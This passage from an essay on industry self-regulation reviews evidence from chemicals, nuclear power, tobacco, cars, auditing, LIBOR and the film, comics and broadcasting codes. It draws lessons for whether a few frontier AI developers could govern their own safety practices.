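The researchers used reports of toxic emissions that companies had to file with the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given line of business. A plant that emitted more than expected got a worse score, which let them compare members with non-members that did similar work.

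Members did not improve faster than non-members. In one analysis they improved more slowly. In another, which removed fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that method used evidence only from firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed it.

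The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members began cutting their emissions faster while members continued at their earlier pace, possibly because the programme drew public attention to the companies that hadn't joined. Members could also have looked dirtier than they were if they reported their emissions more carefully than other firms.

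The pattern of membership gives some support to Olson's theory that firms with the most at stake will provide a common benefit. Companies that were large, well known or specialised in chemicals were more likely to join. So were companies that polluted more than expected, perhaps because membership gave them some protection from critics and lawsuits.

In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, Lenox (2006) used ten years of data to study why companies stayed in the programme when others were free riding. The evidence suggested that they stayed to preserve something that benefited the whole industry, rather than for advantages that only members received. In his 2003 paper, Lenox suggested that the programme would probably have collapsed without leading members such as Dow and DuPont. A few large companies may thus be able to sustain a scheme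 in an industry with many firms, though in this case they did not make the other members comply.

Expulsion might have helped. Lenox also described a comparison of four trade-association programmes, covering more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles and paper. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting the worst polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Because the comparison covered only four programmes, he offered expulsion only as a likely explanation.

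### Share prices, pollution and accidents

Responsible Care looks more successful by other measures. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) studied how 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. It compared each firm's share price in the five days after each accident with the price expected had the accident not happened.

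Before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the average accident reduced the value of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. The loss rose to about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and became negligible after the programme began. Accidents at member companies now did less damage to the rest of the industry, but members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident.

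Barnett and King think better communication may explain this. Member companies held thousands of plant tours, and the association coordinated responses to emergencies. Investors may have become less worried that one accident would bring new laws or lost sales for the whole industry. That could happen even if the plants were no cleaner. In the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King expressed concern that the public and regulators might trust such programmes too much.

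Later work on pollution was less favourable than the original study. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. This is a large effect, since pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year.

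The same two economists found the opposite for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which they calculated would still save $180 million a year.

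Members may have taken accidents more seriously because an explosion immediately costs a plant's owner money, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. If so, a joint scheme may achieve the most where its members already have their own reasons to be careful. AI developers might then cooperate readily on protecting their models from theft, which would hurt them directly, but less readily on preventing harm to people who are not their customers.

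The association eventually strengthened the programme by adding outside checks and a system for disciplining members, and in 2005 it made independent certification compulsory, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King reported that members had since become more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. The association made these changes while it still had a large membership.

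### Nuclear power operators

American nuclear power is harder to reconcile with the view that self-regulation succeeds because an industry has few firms. The companies licensed to run the country's nuclear plants belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects how safely they run them. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

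King and Lenox note that fewer companies took part in INPO than in Responsible Care, so the number of firms may have helped. But Responsible Care had 130 or more chemical companies, so a programme could have fewer members and still be much larger than an industry of four or five firms. King and Lenox also identify two other differences between the programmes, either of which could explain INPO's success.

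The first is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees nuclear plants. INPO could not close a plant, but it could report its inspectors' findings to the NRC. It did so twice, and in one case the NRC inspected the plant itself and ordered a shutdown. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility that ignored INPO therefore risked a federal shutdown order as well as the disapproval of its peers.

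Government regulation also limited competition between the utilities. A company that closed a reactor for repairs had less reason to fear that another would take its customers, so it had less to lose by being cautious. The Australian finding was that competition helps, probably because a firm needs some reason to follow a code. For Australian insurers, that reason was the risk of losing customers. The NRC could give nuclear utilities a reason even though competition was limited. Frontier AI developers are in a more difficult position than the utilities, because each could gain customers while a competitor paused.

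The utilities also had an unusually strong interest in one another's safety. INPO's founding chairman, whom Barnett and King quote, said that each licensee was "a hostage of each other licensee", since an accident at any plant would affect all of them. The threat of direct losses may have mattered as well. The researcher Jack Barkenbus, cited by Tasman Asia Pacific, argued in 1983 that the industry's self-regulation would succeed only if a utility expected to lose a lot of money from an accident.

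The contrast between the two programmes leads King and Lenox to suggest that effective self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge each firm and have no stake in the outcome. An agency such as the NRC or independent certifiers could impose these penalties. If King and Lenox are right, concentration can help firms write rules and detect violations, but firms may still need an outsider to punish violators.

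### What the evidence cannot settle

Very few of these studies compare industries. The Responsible Care research covers thousands of plants but only one programme, so it can show how members differed from non-members but not what would have happened if the industry had had five firms. Nuclear power differed from chemicals in its number of firms, its level of competition and the strength of its regulator. Separating the effects of these differences would require studying many more industries, including some that differed mainly in their number of firms.

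Comparisons are harder still because companies choose whether to join a programme, and those that join may already differ from those that don't. Researchers try to correct for this, but the result can depend heavily on the method. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's larger estimate of accidents prevented relies on the assumption that pollution regulators pushed some firms to join without otherwise affecting their accident rates. Their smaller estimate comes from matching members with similar non-members, which can give misleading results if the two groups differ in ways not recorded in the data.

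Industries also select themselves into self-regulation. Nash observes that American trade associations' environmental codes have emerged only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. A simple comparison of industries with and without codes could therefore make the codes look harmful, because the industries that adopted them had worse problems to begin with. It could also miss concentrated industries that never adopted a code because their firms were powerful enough to block legislation without one.

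Finally, researchers disagree about what counts as success. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial dispute over whether voluntary pollution programmes work. Some researchers find them quite effective, while others find them useless or worse. Even for Responsible Care alone, the results depend on the measure. Members had fewer accidents, but their pollution did not fall any faster than other firms', and the industry's share prices became less sensitive to accidents. By the share-price measure, an AI agreement would be a success if it reassured investors while developers went on taking the same risks.

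## Concentrated industries whose self-regulation failed

A few firms can find it easy to reach an agreement and still have no interest in one that protects the public. Suppose that delaying a risky model costs an AI developer $100 million, as in the earlier example, but that each delay now saves the four developers only $60 million between them and saves people outside the industry $500 million. The public would want every developer to wait, but the developers would release their models because, as a group, they would spend $100 million on each delay to save $60 million. All four would release even if they could trust and monitor each other perfectly, and so would a single company formed by merging them.

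Having few firms makes free riding easier to prevent, but it doesn't help when the firms' shared interest conflicts with the public's. Cigarette makers, carmakers and auditors in the United States, and the banks that set a benchmark interest rate in London, cooperated for years under their own rules, and in each case a government or a court eventually intervened.

### Cigarette makers

In the early 1950s, six companies sold nearly all the cigarettes in the United States. In December 1953, after newspapers reported that tobacco tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the biggest companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to set up a joint research committee. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building.

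The Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) introduced itself on 4 January 1954 with an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It appeared in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans, according to *Failed promises of the cigarette industry and its effect on consumer misperceptions* (2002). *TIRC Announced*, a summary in an archive of industry documents, lists 14 sponsors, some of them trade associations. Liggett & Myers, one of the six big cigarette makers, did not take part.

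In the advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (1954) promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". It said a nationally respected scientist would direct the work and scientists with no interest in the cigarette business would advise on it. The companies also called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", which Time magazine quoted that week.

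The companies funded science largely to create doubt. John Hill, the head of the public relations firm, persuaded the chief executives that supporting research would serve them better than shunning it. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes a strategy of using the money to amplify scientists who still questioned the link between smoking and disease. Tobacco Tactics adds that the companies wanted to keep smokers from quitting and to protect themselves in court.

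In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The cigarette makers responded with an advertising code that barred advertisements aimed at people under 21. The code's administrator could fine a company up to $100,000, but companies were free to resign from the code, and Lorillard did so in 1966. Members also kept advertising during television programmes that millions of teenagers watched.

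Laws gradually replaced the code. Congress required warnings on cigarette packs in 1965 and passed a ban on television and radio advertising in 1969, according to the comparison of national rules in *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China*. By then the companies had offered to stop advertising on television themselves if Congress would protect them from antitrust suits. They agreed on this restraint easily because it served their commercial interests. Regulators had ordered broadcasters in 1967 to balance cigarette advertisements with anti-smoking messages, and most of those messages stopped once the advertisements did.

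The research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, lasted until 1998, when a settlement with the states dissolved it and two similar bodies, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*. In 2006 a federal judge ruled against the companies in a racketeering case and ordered them to publish corrections. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* dates the first televised corrections to November 2017, nearly 64 years after the Frank Statement.

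Documents from other countries suggest that some tobacco companies never expected voluntary codes to work. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company. The document shows that the companies knew their voluntary agreements on labels and marketing were ineffective, and promoted them to head off binding rules and gain access to ministers. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* reports that planners there drew up marketing practices that the industry could give up voluntarily, in the hope that this would "put the matter to bed" for years. Maxwell and colleagues' model of pre-emption assumes that firms really clean up to avoid a law, whereas the tobacco companies tried to avoid one while changing much less.

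### Carmakers

General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors built nearly all American cars in the 1960s. By then, scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust. In 1955 the carmakers signed an agreement, through their trade association, to share pollution-control patents royalty-free. They presented it as a way to get better devices to the public sooner.

In January 1969 the Department of Justice sued the four companies and their association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back pollution control. According to the complaint, they had agreed that none of them would announce or install a device before the others, and that they would assess outside inventors' patents together to avoid bidding against each other.

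Events in California made the allegation plausible. State law would require exhaust controls on new cars soon after officials approved two workable devices. The carmakers said they could not fit any before the 1967 models. In June 1964 California approved four devices made by independent companies, which made controls mandatory starting with the 1966 models. Within about two months, the carmakers announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

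The companies settled in 1969 without a trial or any admission, so no court ruled on the government's account. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and made them license their patents to others. Congress then passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, which called for cuts of about 90 percent in the main exhaust pollutants by the middle of the decade. The companies won extensions, but most of their 1975 models had catalytic converters.

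Sharing patents free of charge resembles the cooperation on safety research that many people want from AI developers. It also removed most of the carmakers' reward for inventing something, because a company that developed a good device would have to give it to its competitors and would gain no sales from having it first. If the government's other claims were correct, no company had to fear that a competitor would show what was possible with a cleaner car.

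### Auditors

A company that sells shares to the public must have an independent accounting firm check its accounts. In 1977, with Congress threatening to intervene, the American accounting profession created a peer review system in which firms inspected one another every three years. A Public Oversight Board of eminent outsiders monitored the reviews.

Eight firms dominated auditing at the time. Mergers reduced them to five by 1998, and one of the five, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002. The remaining four audited companies that accounted for 99 percent of American public companies' sales, according to a 2003 study by Congress's General Accounting Office.

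No big accounting firm ever failed a peer review. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report around the end of 2001, about a month after the energy company Enron went bankrupt amid an accounting fraud. Andersen had audited Enron, but Deloitte's review did not cover that audit.

The big audit firms that reviewed each other's audits had reasons to be lenient. Each knew that another big firm would soon inspect its own work, and they all ran similar businesses. They also depended on fees from the companies they audited. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, and a partner who challenged Enron's accounts risked losing both fees.

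The oversight board could do little about this because it had no power to punish firms and the profession funded it. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted the board to examine whether auditors were holding shares in companies they audited. PricewaterhouseCoopers alone had just disclosed about 8,000 violations of the independence rules. The profession's association at first refused to pay for the work. The board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002, after the SEC's chairman proposed a replacement without consulting the board.

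That summer Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC supervises the board, and at most two of its five members may be accountants. The board collects mandatory fees from public companies, and its own staff inspect the biggest audit firms every year. The Act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, although those companies still choose and pay their auditors.

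### The banks that set LIBOR

The London interbank offered rate, or LIBOR, was a daily estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Loans and other contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on it. The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, ran the rate from 1986, and a committee drawn largely from the banks oversaw the rules.

In the late 2000s, 16 banks set the dollar Libor rate. Every morning each bank submitted the rate at which it thought it could borrow. The British Bankers' Association's agent discarded the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the other eight. This was supposed to stop any one bank from distorting the result, but a single bank could still do so.

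Suppose that the honest figures run from 5.01 to 5.16 percent in steps of 0.01. The middle eight run from 5.05 to 5.12, and their average is 5.085 percent. The bank at 5.12 now submits 5.01 instead. The agent discards the false figure, but the middle eight shift down and now run from 5.04 to 5.11, so the average falls to 5.075 percent. If the bank owes interest at LIBOR on $10 billion for three months, it saves

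$10 billion × 0.0001 × ¼ = $250,000.

Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted the figures, and sometimes people at other banks, for rates that would help their positions. During the 2007–2009 financial crisis, some banks also submitted figures that were too low, because a high figure would have suggested that other banks did not trust them. Newspapers and market participants raised the problem in 2008. The association held a review but left the method largely unchanged.

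Starting in 2012, regulators in several countries fined banks a total of about $9 billion for manipulating LIBOR. Courts later overturned the convictions of several traders, but the banks had already admitted serious misconduct in their settlements. Britain put LIBOR under a statutory regulator in 2013, and a new company took over its administration in 2014. The last panel of banks stopped submitting dollar rates in June 2023. Lenders now mostly use rates calculated from actual transactions, which leave much less to a bank's judgment.

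### Concentration or the lack of an outside check

Self-regulation failed in different ways. Cigarette makers agreed to hide the dangers of smoking, and the carmakers allegedly agreed to delay a remedy. Auditors and banks were lenient with one another, and auditors also depended on clients who could dismiss them.

| Industry | Firms | Main failure | Would having more firms have helped? | What replaced self-regulation |
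|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Six, with nearly all sales | Agreement to hide | Probably | Warning labels, a broadcasting ban and court orders |
| Cars | Four, with nearly all American production | Alleged agreement to delay | Probably | Federal emission limits |
| Auditing | Eight, later five | Mutual leniency and dependence on clients | Probably not | A public inspector |
| LIBOR | 16 for the dollar rate | Mutual leniency and false figures | Partly | A statutory regulator, then rates based on transactions |

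Concentration probably mattered most in helping companies hide information and delay action. An agreement to do either fails as soon as one informed company breaks it, so four or six companies can keep one much more easily than a hundred can. In California, independent device makers outside the carmakers' agreement exposed its weakness within months. The cigarette makers stayed together longer, until Liggett acknowledged in 1997 that smoking causes cancer and handed over internal documents as part of a settlement. Liggett was by then the smallest of the major cigarette makers, and so the most likely to leave first, according to Ivaldi and colleagues' analysis of price-fixing.

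Self-regulation can be lenient even in an industry that is not concentrated, as the chemical makers' Responsible Care programme showed. In auditing, having many more firms might have made matters worse, because each would have depended more heavily on its largest client. More banks would have weakened the incentive to manipulate LIBOR without removing it. With 32 banks spread evenly over the same range of rates, one false figure would have moved the average about half as far, but a bank with a large enough position would still have found it worthwhile to submit one.

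All four cases lacked an effective outside check. The auditing case comes closest to an experiment, because the industry became more concentrated just as a new board began inspecting it. Peer reviewers had never failed a big firm, but the board's inspectors have found serious deficiencies in the big firms' work year after year. Similarly, the same four carmakers that had pleaded for time in the 1960s fitted catalytic converters in the 1970s, when federal law gave them a deadline.

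Neither comparison isolates a single cause, because the new laws changed several things at once. This section covers only industries whose self-regulation failed, so the four cases show that having few firms is not enough for self-regulation to work, but not how often it fails in concentrated industries.

Outside oversight can also fail. The SEC had authority over auditors long before Enron. *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets* (Irwin, 2012) discusses Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, which both the SEC and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, failed to catch. In 2019, the audit firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the new audit oversight board planned to inspect. After each scandal, outsiders gained the power to inspect firms themselves and to act on what they found.

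### Financial self-regulation as a model for AI

In a September 2026 essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, former Treasury official Graham Steele treats finance as a warning for AI. He argues that self-regulatory bodies could be one piece of AI regulation "but never the entire thing". He wants rules that keep up with the technology without locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. That concern bears on market concentration because the firms that can most easily write joint rules could also gain the most from writing them against newcomers.

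The history of securities regulation supports much of his case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank with very different politics from Roosevelt's, recounts it in an article on AI. In 1934, Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Another law soon extended the arrangement to dealers who traded outside the exchanges. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve, change and add to the industry's rules.

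In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police dealers who had kept trading costs high for investors. The association had to give people from outside the industry a majority on its board. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has now asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority again. If that report is correct, safeguards adopted after a scandal may need defending long after people have forgotten the scandal.

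Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, gives the best reply to Steele. He accepts that the industry cannot be left to supervise itself, and proposes a private body with these constraints:

- Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 computing operations, and a federal agency would control that threshold.
- Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Member companies would elect the industry governors, so that no company had a seat of its own.
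- The agency could demand a rule by a deadline and write one itself if the body's answer was inadequate. It could also enforce the rules directly.
- The money would come from a charge on providers of computing power, which would weaken any one developer's hold over the budget.

Several of these provisions would have helped with the failures in auditing. The Public Oversight Board had independent members, but it could not punish anyone and had to ask the profession for money. Auditors also inspected one another, whereas under Thomas's plan permanent staff would inspect developers.

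He also explains why Congress should not create an ordinary agency. Good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year. Congress does not let civil servants earn that much, but it has repeatedly allowed self-regulatory bodies to use industry funding and flexible hiring. The president can also now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but would not have that power over a private board.

Thomas is less convincing when he argues that members will support strict enforcement because they want their competitors scrutinized. Deloitte competed with Andersen and still gave it a clean report. A firm that expects to be reviewed next year has reason to prefer leniency, especially in a small group whose members will deal with one another for decades. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), which favours the idea overall, points out that FINRA oversees more than 3,200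 firms, while an AI body might begin with a handful. Each member would have far more influence over such a body than any broker has over FINRA, which would make it easier to capture even though a small group can agree on rules more easily.

Cato prefers several specialized bodies, each supervised by a federal agency with expertise in its field, such as cybersecurity or biology. These bodies would develop and run the tests, and the government would keep the power to fine a developer or block a release. Competition among the bodies might improve the tests, but it might also recreate the auditors' problem if developers could choose the most lenient evaluator. Cato recognizes this danger and would limit it with minimum federal standards.

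Steele and Thomas both want a public authority to have the final word, but they differ over how much work to give the private body beneath it. The voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 falls well short of either position. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight, and the Atlantic Council argues in *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

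### Firms that lose when the harm occurs

The four cases suggest a condition to add to the argument for concentration: the dominant firms must themselves lose if the harm occurs, and lose enough to make preventing it worthwhile. Call the industry's share of the avoided harm λ (lambda). The firms have a joint interest in restraint only if

λ × total harm avoided > cost of restraint.

In the example at the start, a delay costs $100 million and avoids $560 million of harm, of which the developers would bear $60 million, or 11 percent. Their share, λ, would have to exceed 18 percent for a joint delay to save them money. If the law made them pay for a tenth of the losses to outsiders, the industry's saving would rise by $50 million to $110 million, and the developers would want a joint delay. But each would still receive only $27.5 million of the benefit from its own delay, so they would still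 have to overcome free riding, and having few firms becomes an advantage only at this point.

The condition for self-regulation is that one firm's failure threatens the others, however many firms there are. Nuclear operators met it unusually well, since an accident at any plant threatened all of them. The legal scholar Saule Omarova calls this shared exposure a "community of fate" and treats it as the basis for self-regulation. Her article *Wall Street as Community of Fate* compares banks with the nuclear and chemical industries and considers how the public safety net affects banks' incentives. A bank that expects a government rescue has less to fear from another bank's recklessness. The auditors also had little shared exposure, since Andersen's competitors took over many of its clients when it collapsed.

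The prospect of eventual losses may not be enough to make companies regulate themselves. The cigarette makers agreed in 1998 to pay the states more than $200 billion, but smoking takes decades to kill people, and executives in 1954 could expect to retire long before any such payment came due. At 10 percent interest, a payment of $1 billion due in 30 years is worth about $57 million today.

Liability can also encourage concealment. Tobacco companies denied that smoking was dangerous partly because admitting it would have helped smokers sue them. Liability encourages care only if a company expects to pay for the harm whether or not it discloses what it knows. That usually requires someone outside the industry who can find out about the harm.

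Very large harms create a further difficulty because a company cannot lose more than it has. A developer worth $500 billion could bear at most 10 percent of the cost of a $5 trillion disaster and 1 percent of the cost of a $50 trillion one. Its managers might be horrified by either disaster for other reasons, but its financial reason for caution would be the same in both cases.

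## Content codes that collapsed when new producers entered

American film studios, comic-book publishers and broadcasters each ran a code that most of their industry obeyed for decades. The codes worked only in the sense that firms complied, since they restricted much that would trouble few people now. All three eventually collapsed. A common explanation, that newcomers with no stake in the old arrangement broke the codes, fits film fairly well, comics only with a correction, and television hardly at all. To the extent that it holds, it is a warning against assuming that frontier AI will have few developers for as long as restraint needs to last.

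Each code also relied on gatekeepers. A gatekeeper is a firm that controls something every producer needs, such as cinemas, distribution or chips, and can refuse it to those who break a code.

### Film

A Jesuit priest and a publisher of film trade papers wrote the Production Code in 1929, and the studios' trade association adopted it the next year. It was only advisory at first. According to *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, a history of film censorship in the 1950s, from 1934 a Production Code Administration read scripts and viewed finished films, and the association's members agreed to release nothing without its seal. The Administration's head, Joseph Breen, told a new employee "I am the Code!" and said not to bother reading the rules.

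The five largest studios also owned cinemas, and Digital History's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc. (1947)* reproduces the figures. In 1945 the five had interests in 3,137 of 18,076 American cinemas, or about 17 percent. Even if one studio had owned them all, that share would have added only about 300 points to the HHI. But in the 92 cities with more than 100,000 people, at least 70 percent of the first-run cinemas, which showed new films first and earned the most from them, were affiliated with the five. Thirty-eight of those cities had no independent first-run cinema. The studios filled many of the remaining screens through block booking, which made a cinema take a whole package of films to get the few it wanted. A producer without a seal could still get a film shown, but could seldom earn back its cost.

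The U.S. Supreme Court ended this control with *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc* (1948), an antitrust ruling that outlawed block booking and led the studios to sell their cinemas. RKO and Paramount settled within a year. MGM held out until 1955, according to *Chapitre VII. Crise du dispositif (1948-1968)*, a chapter in a French history of Hollywood censorship.

"The Moon Is Blue", a light comedy whose heroine stays chaste but talks frankly about seduction and virginity, tested the code in 1953. Breen had talked Paramount and Warner out of buying the play. Its director, Otto Preminger, made the film independently, and his contract with the distributor, United Artists, did not require a seal. When Breen refused one, United Artists left the trade association to escape a $25,000 fine. One cinema chain cancelled its bookings, but three others, with about 2,400 cinemas between them, showed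 the film. All three had belonged to studios a few years earlier, when exclusion from the studios' cinemas was the real penalty for lacking a seal. The studios no longer owned those cinemas, and the fine would have been less than 1 percent of the film's $4 million receipts.

The sale of the cinemas also weakened the Code's most powerful outside supporter. The Legion of Decency, a Catholic organisation that could call on millions of people to boycott a film, had preferred to pressure a handful of studios. Now it had to pressure cinema owners across the country, and its campaign against "The Moon Is Blue" deterred few of them from showing the film.

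Imports weakened the Code more gradually. The 1949 text of the Code, reproduced in The Silver Scream's *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*, says that most foreign films shown in American cinemas also conformed to it. Roberto Rossellini's "Open City", shot in Rome for about $18,000, contained torture and drug dealing, yet Breen's New York office gave it a seal, expecting only a small audience of enthusiasts. It took in $3 million. The film broke no rule, but its success showed American producers that adults would pay for something other than family entertainment. The number of independent producers in the United States rose from 40 in 1945 to 165 in 1955.

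Enforcement loosened as producers found they could do without the seal. In 1955 a British film, "I Am a Camera", was released without one, and Preminger announced that he would release a film about heroin addiction the same way. That August, Breen's successor, Geoffrey Shurlock, approved "Tea and Sympathy", a story about adultery and suspected homosexuality that his office had resisted since 1953. The historian Jerold Simmons suspects that Shurlock compromised because he feared losing his remaining authority. The association relaxed the Code in 1956, and some studios set up subsidiaries to distribute films that the Code office had never seen. In November 1968 the association replaced the Code with age ratings, which limit who may watch a film and leave its content to the producer.

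New entry coincided with several other changes. *The Decline of the Code* also lists a free-speech ruling, more liberal public attitudes and television. The 1952 ruling concerned another Rossellini film, "The Miracle", which New York had banned as sacrilegious, and it gave films constitutional protection against government censors. A private association could still refuse a seal to any film, but the studios had adopted the Code largely to keep government censors away, and the ruling made those censors less of a threat.

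Changing taste probably mattered more. Weekly cinema attendance fell from 90 million in 1946 to 40 million in 1960, and the studios needed films that people could not see on television. Warner released "A Streetcar Named Desire" in 1951 with a seal, after 68 changes, and its success persuaded other studios to make films for adults. The studios would surely have loosened the Code in time even without newcomers, but new entry explains why they could not choose the pace. Independent producers had worked in Hollywood before 1948, too, and the Code had mostly contained them. They threatened it once they could book the best cinemas, so the antitrust ruling was partly responsible for what they did afterwards.

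### Comics

The comic-book publishers copied the film studios' solution. In 1954 a Senate subcommittee investigated whether comics caused juvenile delinquency, and that October the publishers formed an association and adopted a Comics Code with 41 provisions. Amy Kiste Nyberg, a historian of the Code, writes that comics received the Code's seal only if they suited the youngest readers.

The publishers did not own any shops, but the wholesalers who delivered comics to newsstands along with other magazines agreed to handle only titles with the seal. Nyberg calls these wholesalers the Code's "enforcement arm". William Gaines, who published crime and horror comics under the name EC, at first refused to join the association, but gave in when the wholesalers would not carry his comics. A year later he quarrelled with the association, resigned and closed his comic-book business. He kept "Mad", which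 fell outside the Code because he published it as a magazine.

Wholesalers made exceptions for Dell, then the biggest comics publisher, and for Classics Illustrated. Neither published the kind of comic that had prompted the code. An industry code can evidently survive without the industry's largest firm if that firm does not want to do what the code forbids.

The seal requirement did not always keep unapproved comics off newsstands. In 1971 Marvel wanted to publish a Spider-Man story about drug abuse. The association refused permission, so Marvel published it without the seal, and newsstands sold it. The association called a special meeting to rebuke Marvel, which promised not to do it again. The association also rewrote the Code to allow stories about drugs. Gaines had lost his business over a similar dispute, but wholesalers could not drop Marvel as easily.

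Shops that sold only comics gave publishers a second route to readers. Their number grew from 30 in 1974 to 800 in 1979, according to TwoMorrows Publishing's *American Comic Book Chronicles*, and to about ten thousand by 1993, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. They bought from specialist distributors, who did not insist on the seal. Because the shops could not return unsold copies, a publisher could print an odd or risky title to order and lose little if it failed.

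A publisher's decision whether to bother with the seal then came down to arithmetic. Let g be the share of a comic's sales that goes through outlets that require the seal. Suppose that dropping the seal, and with it the Code's restrictions, multiplies sales in the other outlets by k. If price and costs stay the same, the publisher gains by dropping the seal when

k × (1 − g) > 1.

Comichron (2011), a site that compiles comics sales, estimates that one issue of "Superman" in 1985 sold 59,900 copies on newsstands and about 36,800 through comic shops, so g, the newsstand share, was about 0.62. Without the seal, the comic would have had to sell 2.6 times as many copies in the shops to make up for the newsstands, which was hopeless for Superman, and DC kept the seal. But DC took the seal off "Swamp Thing", a horror comic for adults, in 1984. Deverell's *This isn’t a mudhole… It’s an operating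 table* quotes an editor's claim that orders from the shops had risen by half in six months. If shop sales grow by that much (k = 1.5), dropping the seal pays when newsstands account for less than a third of sales. The rise in orders may well owe more to the new writer, Alan Moore, than to the missing seal.

The formula does not include the number of publishers. With g at 0.95, an unapproved comic would have had to sell twenty times as well in the shops, so all publishers would have kept the seal even if there had been a hundred of them. With g at 0.2, both publishers in a market of two might have dropped it.

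Through the 1980s the larger publishers sold comics approved under the Comics Code on newsstands and unapproved ones in comic shops. The Marvel editor Brevoort (2019) points out in *The World According To 1984* that most Marvel comics still sold through newsstands that year. But newsstand sales were falling faster than shop sales were growing, and Paul Gravett, a writer on comics, notes that the Code eventually covered only a minority of the comics sold. Marvel left in 2001 and introduced its own ratings. DC announced its departure in January 2011 and Archie followed soon afterwards, which ended the Code.

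New publishers such as Comico and Eclipse used comic shops to sell work that the Code would have blocked. But the firms that finally abandoned the Code had run it for half a century, so new producers explain less of its collapse than new retailers do. The seal would have lost its value as newsstands declined, even if nobody had entered publishing. The collapse also owed something to readers growing older and wanting different stories. The same change in taste had already led publishers to loosen the Code in 1971, but wholesalers still controlled nearly all sales then, and publishers went on obeying it. Free-speech rulings seem to have mattered very little.

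### Television

The National Association of Broadcasters adopted its Television Code in December 1951. The Code covered sex, violence and drinking in programmes, and it limited how many minutes of advertising a station could air each hour. Stations that followed it could display a Seal of Good Practice. The association could punish a station only by taking the seal away, which viewers hardly noticed. In 1959 several stations lost or gave up the seal over advertisements for a haemorrhoid treatment and carried on broadcasting.

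The stronger control came from limited access to broadcasting. Nobody could open a television station without a federal licence, and few were available. Three networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, supplied most of the popular programmes, and each employed its own censors, so a producer who wanted a national audience had to satisfy one of the three. Broadcasters also had a reason to behave, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could decline to renew their licences.

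The courts were mainly responsible for weakening this code. In 1975 the broadcasters, under pressure from the FCC's chairman, agreed to keep early evening programmes suitable for families. Writers and producers sued, and the next year a federal judge ruled that the government had used the industry's code to get around the constitutional protection of speech. A higher court later set the judgment aside on procedural grounds, but by then the broadcasters had become wary of enforcing programme standards together.

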